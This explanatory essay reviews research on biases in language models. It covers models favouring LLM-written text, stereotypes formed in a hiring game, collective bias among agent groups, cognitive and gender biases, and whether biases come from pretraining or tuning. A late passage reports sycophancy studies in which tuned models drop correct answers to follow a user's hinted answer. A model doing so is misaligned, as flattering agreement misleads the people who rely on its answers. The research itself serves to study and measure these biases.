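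In the second part, a model read each of 100 scientific papers without its abstract and wrote a new abstract. Another model saw both abstracts and chose which paper to include in a literature review. The models' first abstracts were two to three times as long as the human ones, so Laurito and colleagues told the models to match the human length. Otherwise, a preference for longer text could have been mistaken for a preference for text written by models.

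As a human baseline, research assistants made the same choices without knowing who had written each version. The table shows how often each judge chose GPT-4's version. The figures for people exclude "no preference" answers because the figures for models exclude invalid answers.

| Judge | Chose GPT-4's product description | Chose GPT-4's abstract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 70% |
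| Llama-3-70b | 89% | 82% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95% | 82% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 53% | 52% |
| People | 30% | 65% |

For products, most models strongly preferred GPT-4's descriptions, while people preferred the human-written ones. Strictly speaking, this is a reversed bias, but it still counts against the amplification view, because a model that had copied and exaggerated these people's taste would have chosen the human descriptions. The preference also didn't depend on asking for a sales pitch. GPT-4 still chose its own descriptions 87% of the time when Laurito and colleagues left out the original title and the instruction to attract buyers.

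Laurito and colleagues call the result for papers inconclusive. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, which may have been better. A well-written abstract is some evidence of a well-written paper, so it is more reasonable to judge a paper by its abstract than a product by its advertisement. Most of the models preferred GPT-4's abstracts more often than people did, which could reflect an amplified bias or a better ability to judge quality.

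The human baseline is weak because the assistants were not real shoppers and made only 214 choices about GPT-4's product descriptions. Laurito and colleagues describe this part of the study as preliminary. They also acknowledge that models might be better than people at spotting good products from advertisements, though they think this unlikely. The journal version, *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), also concludes that models chose items presented by LLMs more often on average than people did. The preprint tested models from 2024 or earlier, so its figures may not hold for current ones.

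If LLMs continue to favor text written by LLMs, people could have to pay for access to a good model to be judged fairly by other people's models, whether they are selling a product or submitting a paper to a reviewer who uses an LLM. Laurito and colleagues also worry that AI agents trading with one another could pass over people who write for themselves.

### The hiring game

A model can also form a bias while it works. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game that psychologists had already used on people. The player is a hiring consultant in an imaginary city whose residents come from four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the player sees one vacancy and one applicant from each group, chooses an applicant, and learns whether the hire succeeded. Each success earns a point.

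The game has 20 jobs in four classes, which differ in how competent and how warm people expect the workers to be. Doctors are in the class that is high on both, janitors in the one that is low on both, lawyers in the competent but less warm one, and childcare aides in the warm but less competent one. The player doesn't know that every applicant has the same 90% chance of success in every job.

Suppose a player hires a Tufa doctor and the hire succeeds, as it usually will. The next time the player needs a doctor, another Tufa looks like the safe choice, and the player never learns that the other groups would do just as well. A Weki doctor who happens to fail may be the last Weki the player hires as a doctor. By the end, a few early results can leave the groups with quite different jobs.

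Wu and colleagues measure the outcome with a stratification index based on entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If a group gets a share p₁ of its jobs in the first class, p₂ in the second, and so on, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

A group's entropy is highest, at 2, when its jobs are spread evenly over the four classes. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the four groups, averaged over all runs of the game. It is 0 if every group has an even spread and 2 if each group works in only one class. The table shows what a group with ten jobs would contribute.

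| The group's jobs in the four classes | Entropy | 2 − entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 1.97 | 0.03 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| 7, 2, 1, 0 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |

Random hiring scored 0.25, because chance alone makes the spread somewhat uneven when each group has only about ten jobs. The 200 people in the human baseline scored 0.84, the same as a group with a 7, 2, 1, 0 split. The leading models averaged 1.39. Qwen 2.5-72B came closest to people, scoring 0.89 when it reasoned step by step before choosing. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered directly, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 1.83, which means nearly every group ended up in a single class of jobs.

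Newer and larger models stratified more than older and smaller ones in every family that Wu and colleagues compared. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Newer and larger models looked less biased on BBQ, a standard test that uses single questions to look for familiar stereotypes, and the models that looked fairest on it tended to stratify most in the game. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models are more sensitive to earlier results and so generalize from them sooner. The pattern seems to have continued. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* lists GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest models in the study and reports that models scored 65% higher than people.

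### Whether the models brought the stereotypes with them

The names of the groups are invented, but a model might still associate "Tufa" with some jobs more than others. If so, the Tufa would get the same jobs in every run. Wu and colleagues therefore compared each group's jobs across runs, on a scale from 0 (the same distribution every time) to 1 (no overlap). The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so each group's jobs varied a lot from run to run, as expected if early luck determines them.

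When Wu and colleagues replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs that people associate with each group, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash stratified about as strongly as before. But the scores for variation between runs fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. The same groups kept getting the same jobs, so the models were mostly reproducing stereotypes learned in training. Stratification was similar in the two versions but had different causes, which could not be identified from the stratification index alone.

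Claude Sonnet 4 fits the explanation less well. When it answered directly, its score for variation between runs was only 0.30, no higher than the top score with real groups. Wu and colleagues also had the models fill single vacancies with no earlier results to learn from, and combined 400 of these choices. Claude Sonnet 4's index was 0.234, the highest of any model. The researchers consider this low because random hiring in the main game scored 0.25, but that game has only 40 hires, and chance should normally produce far less unevenness across 400 choices. Claude Sonnet 4 probably had some associations with the names before the game began, which may account for part of its very high score.

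### People in the same game

The main objection to calling these stereotypes a new kind of bias is that people form them too. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) found that a chance first encounter, if rewarding enough, can discourage people from trying alternatives that are as good or better. They collected the human baseline for the hiring game in a later paper, *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*. After the game, people rated some of the invented groups as more competent or caring than others.

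Whether the bias is new or amplified therefore depends on whether one looks at a specific belief or the general tendency. The belief that Tufas make good doctors is new, because nobody held it before the game. But people also tend to sort groups into different jobs, and models amplify that tendency. The average index for models is 65% higher than for people, and nearly twice as far above the score for random hiring (1.14 above it, against 0.59 for people).

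That doesn't mean the models learned the tendency from people. *Costly Exploration* points out that even an optimal decision maker can form false impressions of groups from arbitrary encounters. In the hiring game, a player who only hires Tufa doctors can expect as many points as one who tries every group, so the scoring doesn't discourage the habit. Any learner that repeats what has worked and sees results only for the people it hires could end up with stereotypes. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the mechanism is unique to models, but removing stereotypes from the training text would not prevent this bias.

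Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when the groups do differ. Each group had a 90% chance of success in its best class of jobs, 85% and 80% in two others, and 75% in its worst. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds made no detectable difference. The models' impressions were clearly unreliable, but the test was very hard. Forty rounds give an average of 2.5 results for each of the 16 combinations of group and job class, so even a careful statistician would often choose the wrong group.

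### What reduces the stratification

Wu and colleagues tried many changes to the game to find remedies and the cause. Making the models' answers more random by raising the temperature to 1.5 produced no significant change in three of the four models they tested, and the fourth, Qwen 2.5-72B, still scored 0.91. Reasoning step by step usually lowered the index, but often not significantly.

The result held without the hiring story or points. In one variation, the models assigned refugees from four small indigenous peoples to Canadian cities, and in another they assigned conscripts to military camps. Wu and colleagues told the models only to maximise successful placements. The average index was 1.13 for refugees and 1.26 for conscripts.

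Lowering everyone's chance of success from 90% to 10% helped more, since a player whose hires keep failing has a reason to try someone else. Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 when it reasoned step by step, but was still 1.23 when it answered directly. But real jobs are rarely all so difficult. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what share of the population could succeed in each job and used its answers, which ranged from 6% to 87%, as the chances of success. GPT-4o had hired almost evenly when every chance was 10%, but with these more realistic chances its index was 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first.

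More information about each person also lowered the index. In the refugee version, adding age and education lowered it by an average of 0.70, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by only 0.42. The models seem to rely less on group membership when they have another plausible explanation for success or failure. Claude and Gemini still had indices of around 0.7 with age and education available.

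Finally, Wu and colleagues changed the instructions in four ways. They told the model to be fair, described it as an assistant that values equality and fairness, or said that the city valued diversity. These appeals sometimes worked, but not reliably. The fourth change, a bonus for variety, worked much better. For each hire, the model earned an extra

1 / (1 + n)

points, where n is the number of people from the same group it had already hired for that class of job. The first Tufa in a class therefore earns a bonus of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3.

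Suppose there are ten vacancies in one class. A player can expect 9 points from successful hires whichever groups it hires from. If all ten jobs go to the Tufa, the bonuses add up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93. If the groups get 3, 3, 2 and 2 jobs, the bonuses add up to 6.67, and the expected total rises from 11.9 to 15.7. With the bonus, all the models except Gemini hired more evenly than random assignment and more evenly than people playing for the same bonus.

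The bonus works by making it the best strategy to hire evenly across groups. A model that maximises its score will then spread the jobs around regardless of any stereotypes it has formed, so the result does not show that it has stopped forming them. Wu and colleagues conclude that models need goals that include what people value, because good optimisers respond more reliably to a measurable reward than to a general appeal. However, in a version where each group really was best suited to a different class of jobs, the bonus penalised correct choices and could lower the success rate.

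### Groups of agents

The hiring game has one player, but many planned uses of LLMs involve agents that interact with each other. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied whether a group of such agents can develop a bias that its members lack. In the study, 24 copies of the same model played a naming game. In each round, two agents each chose a letter from a list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

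With each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use a single letter. Over many games, groups settled on some letters far more often than others, even though no letter was better than another. The order of the list could not explain this preference, because Ashery and colleagues shuffled it for every agent in every round.

When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose "A" on their first turn, and the group settled on "A". With a list of ten letters that left out "A", individual agents based on Llama-2-70b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no detectable preference on their first turn, but their groups still favoured particular letters.

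To find out how this happened, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters and followed the agents' choices round by round. In one case, with the letters M and Q, agents showed no detectable preference in the first two rounds. Agents that had matched their partner kept their letter 99.4% of the time, and those that had failed to match switched letters 97.3% of the time.

The bias appeared in the third round. After one sequence of two failures, agents chose M 84.8% of the time. After the same sequence with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time, whereas unbiased agents would have chosen both letters at the same rate. M then became slightly more common, so agents who chose it were more likely to match their next partner and keep it. The small difference grew until every agent used M. Ashery and colleagues found similar collective biases in models without fine-tuning,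 so post-training is not needed to produce them.

After one letter had won, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other. It took more of these agents to overturn a favoured letter than an unfavoured one.

Preferences between letters are harmless, and no people played with the same letters to provide a baseline. It is also debatable whether the group created the bias. Ashery and colleagues call the agents unbiased based on their choices with an empty memory. The difference between 84.8% and 45.1% reflects how a single agent responds to two remembered rounds, and an experimenter could measure it by giving one agent an invented history. In the experiment, the group produced the histories and turned a moderate preference into a unanimous one. A paired test that starts every agent with an empty memory would miss this kind of bias.

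## The view that models reduce or reverse human bias

Models sometimes reduce or reverse human biases. On many psychological tests, larger and newer models make fewer of the errors that people make. In other experiments, models have favoured women or ethnic minorities in cases that were otherwise identical. These results count against any general rule that models amplify human biases or that they create new ones.

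### Questions of belief and questions of preference

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 12 models 16 questions designed to reveal biases in people. Ten questions tested beliefs, such as how likely something is given the evidence, and had correct answers. The other six tested preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble. No gamble is right or wrong for everyone, but expected utility theory requires a person's choices to be consistent with one another.

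One preference question has two versions. In the first, a person has just received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a coin toss for another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, the person has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a coin toss to lose $1,000 or nothing. Both versions offer the same choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an equal chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and the coin toss in the second, which is inconsistent.

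Bini and colleagues asked each model each question 100 times. Here they counted an answer as rational if the model took the certain amount both times, and as human-like if it made the same inconsistent choice as most people. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like answer every time, while Llama 3 70B always gave the rational one.

Of these four large models, Gemini usually gave the rational answer to all ten belief questions, GPT-4 and Claude to eight each, and Llama to five. On the six preference questions, Gemini usually gave the human-like answer to five, Claude to four, and GPT-4 and Llama to three each.

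Bini and colleagues compared each of the four models with an older model and a smaller one from the same company to see how bias changes as models develop. The table shows the average percentage-point change in the share of each kind of answer.

| Comparison | Type of question | Change in rational answers | Change in human-like answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer against older | Belief | +41 | −33 |
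| Newer against older | Preference | −23 | +27 |
| Larger against smaller | Belief | +24 | −16 |
| Larger against smaller | Preference | −33 | +22 (not statistically significant) |

The preference results are less certain because they rest on only six questions. The margin of error on the 23-point fall in rational answers is about 23 points. One size comparison is also doubtful because it treats GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, although GPT-4o scores higher on a standard test of general knowledge. All 12 models date from 2022 to 2024, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

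The "human-like" label does not distinguish inherited biases from amplified ones, because it depends on which answer most people gave, not on how many gave it. If 70% of people made an inconsistent choice and a model made it every time, the model's bias would be larger than theirs but still count as human-like.

Bini and colleagues suggest that human ratings in post-training make a model's preferences more humanlike, while more data and computing power help the model find correct answers. They did not test either explanation.

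### Forecasts and investments

A forecasting task supports the result for beliefs. Models saw a chart of 40 values of a quantity that changes according to

next value = ρ × latest value + a random shock

and predicted the values that would follow. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of each value carries over to the next. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 40, the best forecast is 8, but a forecaster who thinks ρ is 0.6 will predict 24. People tend to overestimate ρ, especially when it is low. The smaller models made the same mistake, while the large models' forecasts of the next value were close to correct.

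Like people, the large models did worse when they had to forecast five steps ahead. They also became more biased when Bini and colleagues told them the general formula, which had made no difference to people in the original experiment.

In an investment task, models saw price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much to invest in each. People invest more when the days that stand out on the chart had high returns. The larger models showed this tendency more than the smaller ones, which Bini and colleagues interpret as a shift towards human preferences. The evidence is weaker than their interpretation suggests, because the smaller models invested slightly less when those days had high returns, and in the GPT and Gemini families the larger model only came closer to showing no effect.

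### What prompting changed

Simple instructions had small effects. When Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 on belief questions. Telling them to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions and had no detectable effect on belief questions.

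On three of the preference questions, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the rational-investor prompt did not improve the answers. Adding a summary of well-known research on human biases, with an instruction to avoid those mistakes, lowered the share of rational answers by 29 percentage points. Yechiam and Tarabeih similarly found that models became loss-averse after reading reports that called loss aversion a bias.

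### Larger models and more detailed prompts

The classic questions that Bini and colleagues used appear in many textbooks, so a model may have learned the answers without learning to avoid the errors. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) reduced this risk by working with psychologists to write 220 new scenarios, which they used to test 45 models for eight cognitive biases. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

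Knipper and colleagues conclude that larger models can reduce bias by up to 39.5%, though their abstract gives the same figure as a share of cases. The figure matches the difference between the most and least biased models, 57.3 − 17.8 = 39.5 percentage points. Those two models differ in much more than size, since one of them, o4-mini, also reasons step by step before answering. The Qwen2.5 family allows a fairer comparison because its models differ mainly in size.

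| Qwen2.5 model (billions of parameters) | Biased answers, all eight biases | Biased answers, representativeness only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 57% |
| 3 | 41% | 50% |
| 7 | 39% | 53% |
| 14 | 34% | 61% |
| 32 | 31% | 60% |
| 72 | 31% | 60% |

Overall bias fell as models grew to 32 billion parameters, then levelled off. Representativeness, which here means guessing someone's job from how well they fit a stereotype, was no lower in the largest models than in the smallest.

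More detailed prompts also reduced bias, though usually by less than the reported maximum of 14.9 points. That drop was in availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. The share of biased answers fell from 27.8% with the least detailed of five kinds of prompt to 12.9% with the fourth. Averaged over all eight biases, the most detailed prompts lowered the share by 4.5 points. Overattribution, blaming a person's character for behaviour that circumstances could explain, rose from 33.3% with the least detailed prompt to 47.7% with the third. Some detailed prompts also told the model to be objective, accurate or fair, so the extra detail may not have caused all of the improvement.

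### Why the evidence on newer models conflicts

These results seem to contradict Marin-Llobet and colleagues' claim that biases grow with each model generation, but the evidence for each comes from different tests. The evidence for a decline comes mostly from questions with a correct or clearly unbiased answer, which a more capable model is more likely to find. Much of the evidence that bias grows with a model's size or generation comes from tasks with no correct answer, such as Bai and colleagues' word lists and the hiring game.

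The preference questions fit this pattern too. They have no single correct answer, and newer models answered them more like people. Greater capability therefore seems to reduce errors that a model can detect, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce other biases.

Knipper and colleagues compared models mainly by size rather than generation. They also did not test people on their scenarios, so a fall in bias from 57% to 31% doesn't show that even the largest Qwen model is less biased than a person.

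### Judgements that favour women

Some biases seem to change direction rather than just shrink. Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, asked three OpenAI models to imagine who had written each of 40 childlike phrases, half typical of girls and half typical of boys. GPT-3.5 always imagined a girl as the author of a phrase about practising football with a cousin called Michael. On a scale from 0 (always following the stereotype) to 1 (always going against it), GPT-3.5 scored 0.05 for girls' phrases and 0.54 for boys'. The later GPT-4o scored 0.03 and 0.25, a smaller asymmetry.

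Fulgu and Capraro also asked GPT-4 whether it would be acceptable to harm someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Its average answer was 1 for harassing a woman and 3.3 for harassing a man. For abuse, the averages were 1 and 4.2. For torture, the victim's gender made little difference.

They attribute these biases to post-training. GPT-3.5 often cited diversity to explain its choice of author. The gap in the moral questions appeared for harassment and abuse, which are central to debates about women's equality, but not for torture.

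Newer models weaken the argument from torture. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) reports similar tests on ten models, eight of which showed a gender asymmetry in at least one test. GPT-5.5 had a gap for both torture (4.22 points) and abuse (5.06 points). In *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), all six models tested were more accepting of violence for a greater good when the victim was a man. The gaps for harassment, abuse and torture were small when no greater good was at stake.

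*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses more ordinary situations. Its test, GAMA-Bench, has 1,298 scenarios in which a narrator describes their own bad behaviour and asks for an opinion. Each scenario has one version that begins "I am a man" and one that begins "I am a woman". Ten recent models replied, and an LLM judge scored the replies. In conflicts between partners, the models put the full blame on male narrators 23 percentage points more often than on female narrators, on average. GPT-5.4, for example, did so for 90% of the men and 68% of the women. In conflicts at work or in public, the average gap was 6 points.

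However, the versions about couples change the victim's gender along with the narrator's. The male narrator has mistreated a girlfriend and the female narrator a boyfriend, so the models may have been responding to the victim's gender. In the public conflicts, only the narrator's gender changes.

In *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the poster's gender from that of the other party's. They took 11,270 disputes from a Reddit forum where users judge whether the poster was at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one with every combination of male and female parties. Four models then gave verdicts. Making the poster a woman lowered the odds of blaming the poster by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other party a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2.

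In one dispute, a man had refused to move near his partner's university because of the cost. Three of the four models found him blameless if the partner was a man and at fault if the partner was a woman. Changing the partner's gender also turns a same-sex couple into a mixed one, but the effect remained when Sharma and colleagues excluded romantic relationships, with odds about two to four times as high. Changing gender altered between 5% and 19% of verdicts. The greater protection of women who are harmed may explain much of the difference between the couples and the public conflicts in GAMA-Bench.

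### Hiring and dilemmas about other groups

In hiring, classic experiments found that employers favoured White applicants, but some models show the opposite bias. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) changed the signs of race and gender in applications for teaching jobs in a large school district and found moderate disparities. According to the magazine Knowledge at Wharton, eleven models rated women and minority applicants slightly higher than White men, often by a few percentage points. The gap persisted when the researchers reworded the task, removed the interview transcripts or described the district as mostly White.

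The researchers warn that the gap may be an overcorrection, in which post-training meant to remove a bias creates the opposite one. The bias is the reverse of the one employers showed in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. But that experiment covered other jobs two decades earlier, so it is a poor human baseline for school recruiters today.

Models do not always reverse human bias. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) tested nine models in 50,400 trials of dilemmas about people from different groups. Open models, which anyone can download, showed stronger preferences for marginalised groups, while closed models tended to favour mainstream groups. Hofmann and colleagues found no reversal in their dialect experiments, perhaps because post-training affects responses to explicit signs of a person's group, such as names and pronouns, more than responses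 to subtle ones.

### Overcorrection or a human norm

Comparisons between training stages give some support to the overcorrection account. Gadhia and colleagues found that OLMo 3 wrote about women more often after each post-training step they reported. Si and colleagues compared versions of a small Qwen model and found that post-training often increased punitive language towards men.

However, people may share these biases. Psychologists have long reported that people judge women more favourably than men on social and moral qualities, a pattern known as the "women are wonderful" effect. Fulgu and Capraro also cite research on dilemmas about self-driving cars in which people slightly preferred to sacrifice men. If people given the matched disputes also blamed men more, the models' bias would be inherited or amplified, even though it runs against the usual idea of sexism. The bias looks reversed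 only when compared with discrimination against women in other settings, such as hiring.

The two explanations are compatible, because a bias that comes from post-training can still have a human origin. Raters who feel more protective of women could reward answers that express this attitude, and post-training could then exaggerate it.

Existing data from the Reddit forum can't settle the matter. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) reports that commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to find a poster blameless if they shared the poster's gender. The gap was 5.4 points when the other person in the dispute was of a different gender from both commenter and poster. The average human verdict therefore depends partly on the proportion of men and women judging. These findings are also correlations across different disputes. A proper baseline would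 require men and women to judge the versions that Sharma and colleagues gave to models.

### How prejudiced decisions can produce a reversed bias

A bias can also reverse when nobody has tried to correct it. In *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020), the economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth analysed programs that learn from the results of prejudiced decisions. They proved that, under certain conditions, the more the original decision-makers discriminated against a group, the more the program favours it.

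Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans at a bank, and all their files are identical. Half of each group are careful with money and half are careless, and loan officers can tell which are which in interviews. Of the careful applicants, 95% would repay a loan, compared with 75% of the careless ones. The officers are prejudiced, so they lend to everyone in group A but only to the careful applicants in group B.

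| Group | Loans made | Repayment rate in the bank's records | Repayment rate if everyone had a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 85% | 85% |
| B | 50 | 95% | 85% |

The bank has repayment records only for people who received loans. A program trained on these records and given only the files will rate group B as safer and favour it, although the two groups are equally reliable.

The result depends on what the program is trained to predict. If the bank trains it to copy the officers' decisions, it will learn that they approved everyone in group A and half of group B, and it will reproduce their prejudice. Reversal also requires the officers to have had information that the program lacks. Given the interview notes, the program would learn that careful borrowers in both groups repay at the same rate. LLMs learn mostly from text, not repayment records, so the result applies most directly to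 a model fine-tuned on the outcomes of a bank's own loans.

### Whether fewer biases mean better decisions

In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question whether reducing cognitive bias is always an improvement. They argue that many of these biases are shortcuts that usually lead people to satisfactory decisions. Whether a shortcut works depends on the situation, so removing biases requires someone to choose which ones to keep. A model used around the world would then spread that choice to people who may not agree with it.

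They also argue that a model without a given bias is not neutral. For example, a self-driving car heading towards three pedestrians could swerve and hit one person instead. A model biased towards inaction would not swerve, but a model without that bias still needs a rule for choosing between the deaths, and any rule expresses a moral view.

The scoring of bias tests raises a similar problem. One example from Knipper and colleagues offers a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 coins and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50 = 150 coins on average, so they count taking the certain 100 as biased. But someone who needs 100 coins for tonight's rent would be sensible to take them. A model that always recommended the gamble would be scored as less biased, even though its advice would be worse for this person.

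Dentella and colleagues describe an opposing position, that developers should remove human-like biases altogether because they obstruct consistent reasoning. This position is most convincing for mistakes that help nobody. Someone who needs their money for rent has a good reason to refuse a gamble, but nobody benefits from misjudging its odds, or from a yes–no bias that reverses a model's advice when the question is reworded. Shortcuts also help people partly because their time and memory are limited, so they are less useful to a model that can do the full calculation.

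A developer could therefore try to correct errors of belief while leaving preferences to the user, but the two are not always easy to separate. Preferring a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate to one described as having a 10% death rate looks like an error, because the two rates are the same fact. But Dentella and colleagues point out that a doctor may choose the positive description because the treatment compares well with the alternatives. In that case, a patient who responds to the wording is using real information that a model trained to ignore wording would miss.

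## How to tell an amplified bias from a new one

The three views differ on where in training a bias arises, whether copying people makes a bias human, and what counts as new. Experiments can answer the first question, but the other two depend partly on definitions. Measurement errors can also make one kind of bias look like another.

### What instruction tuning changes

If post-training creates a bias, the base model should not have it. In *Instructed to Bias* (2023), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues compared base models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, the post-training step that uses sample instructions with good answers. They tested three biases known from psychology, including the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure things. In one version of a question, the model chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The other version multiplied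 both chances by four, to 80% and 100%. A consistent chooser would pick the same prize each time, but people often switch to the certain $3,000.

The bias score is the share of times a model chooses the $3,000 prize when it is certain, minus the share when it is not. GPT-3's base model scored 0.00, a version with instruction tuning 0.24, and a version also trained on human feedback 0.67. Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 with instruction tuning. Most of the other scores rose too.

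A base model may score low because it lacks the bias or because it does the task too badly to show it. A model that answers at random scores 0. In another test, GPT-3's base model almost always chose the last option, whatever it was. When Itzhak and colleagues gave Mistral's base model a few unrelated questions and answers to show the format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's. So Mistral had probably learned this bias in pretraining. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples.

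Random variation can also hide a bias. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions of models that estimate people's perspectives. The post-trained versions made larger systematic errors but varied much less from one answer to the next.

### Swapping the tuning data

Comparing a model before and after tuning cannot show whether the tuning data introduced a bias or only brought out one the model already had. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) describes an experiment designed to distinguish the two. It used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instructions. Tulu-2, which OLMo's developers had used, consists of conversations. Flan, the set for T5, covers more than 1,000 language tasks.

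1. They tuned each base model on its own set and, separately, on the other model's set. This gave four combinations.
2. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which determine chance features of training such as the order of the examples.
3. They tested every resulting model for 32 cognitive biases and recorded its results as a list of 32 scores.
4. They grouped the models by base model and then by tuning data, and checked which grouping put more similar lists together.

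Models with the same base were 11% closer to each other, on average, than to models with the other base (a distance of 1.18 against 1.33). Models with the same tuning data were only 4% closer (1.24 against 1.28). The pattern was the same in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases.

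But the groups overlapped heavily. On a standard measure of separation, where 0 means none and 1 means complete, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by tuning data scored 0.03. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the pretraining text may not explain the whole difference between them. The experiment swapped only instructions and did not test the effect of later training on human ratings or rewards.

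The comparison also cannot detect any effect that both sets of instructions have on every model. Suppose any tuning for chat raises a model's yes–no bias by 0.3. All the lists then shift equally, so the distances between them don't change. The analysis would show no effect of tuning, although tuning had created the entire bias.

The scores for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, help reconcile the two studies. On valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero. After tuning on their original instructions, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. After the swap, most OLMo models still scored below zero and most T5 models above it. The bias became visible only with tuning, but its direction depended on the base model.

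### Different origins for different biases

Stereotypes seem to come mainly from pretraining. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints (copies of models saved at different points in training). They measured whether a model gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italians lazy, than to the same sentence with the opposite adjective. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the preference for stereotypes appeared in the first 7% of pretraining. The preference tended to be stronger where the pretraining text linked the words more closely. Post-training strengthened stereotypes about occupations by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, and weakened them by 9% in Llama 3.2. These tests measure the probability of sentences, so they would miss a change in a model's answers to questions.

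Susceptibility to misleading hints, by contrast, seems to come mainly from tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark by the user that the answer is C, and counted how often a model dropped a correct answer for the one the hint suggested. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 did so about 5,950 times and the base model 11 times. In three other model families, the base model did so less than 4% as often as the tuned one. Base models may have had fewer correct answers to drop, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

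Qwen2.5 was the exception. More answers changed in its base model than in its tuned one. Its developers had used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be the cause but could not test it. If they are right, a bias from one model's post-training can pass to a later model through its pretraining text.

Pretraining seems to have built the mechanism that makes Llama 3.1 agree with a user's opinion, and tuning seems to have strengthened it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies the attention heads responsible, which are parts of the network that move information between words. Of the ten most important heads in the early layers, seven were the same before and after tuning, as were nine of the ten in the later layers. But the ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had more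 than twice the effect they had in the base model.

The clearest case of a bias from post-training involves a coin toss. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models an unfinished message from a user tossing a coin to decide whether to request a harmless or a harmful task, and had them predict how the coin landed. Base models gave the two outcomes nearly equal probabilities, while the tuned Qwen 2.5 14B gave the outcome that led to the harmless task a probability of about 83%.

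OLMo 3.1 had no such bias after instruction tuning. The bias appeared at the next step, when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse chat answers. A related OLMo model, trained on pairs that ranked reasoning instead of chat, never developed it. When Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama, only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases, which also suggests that chat training is the source.

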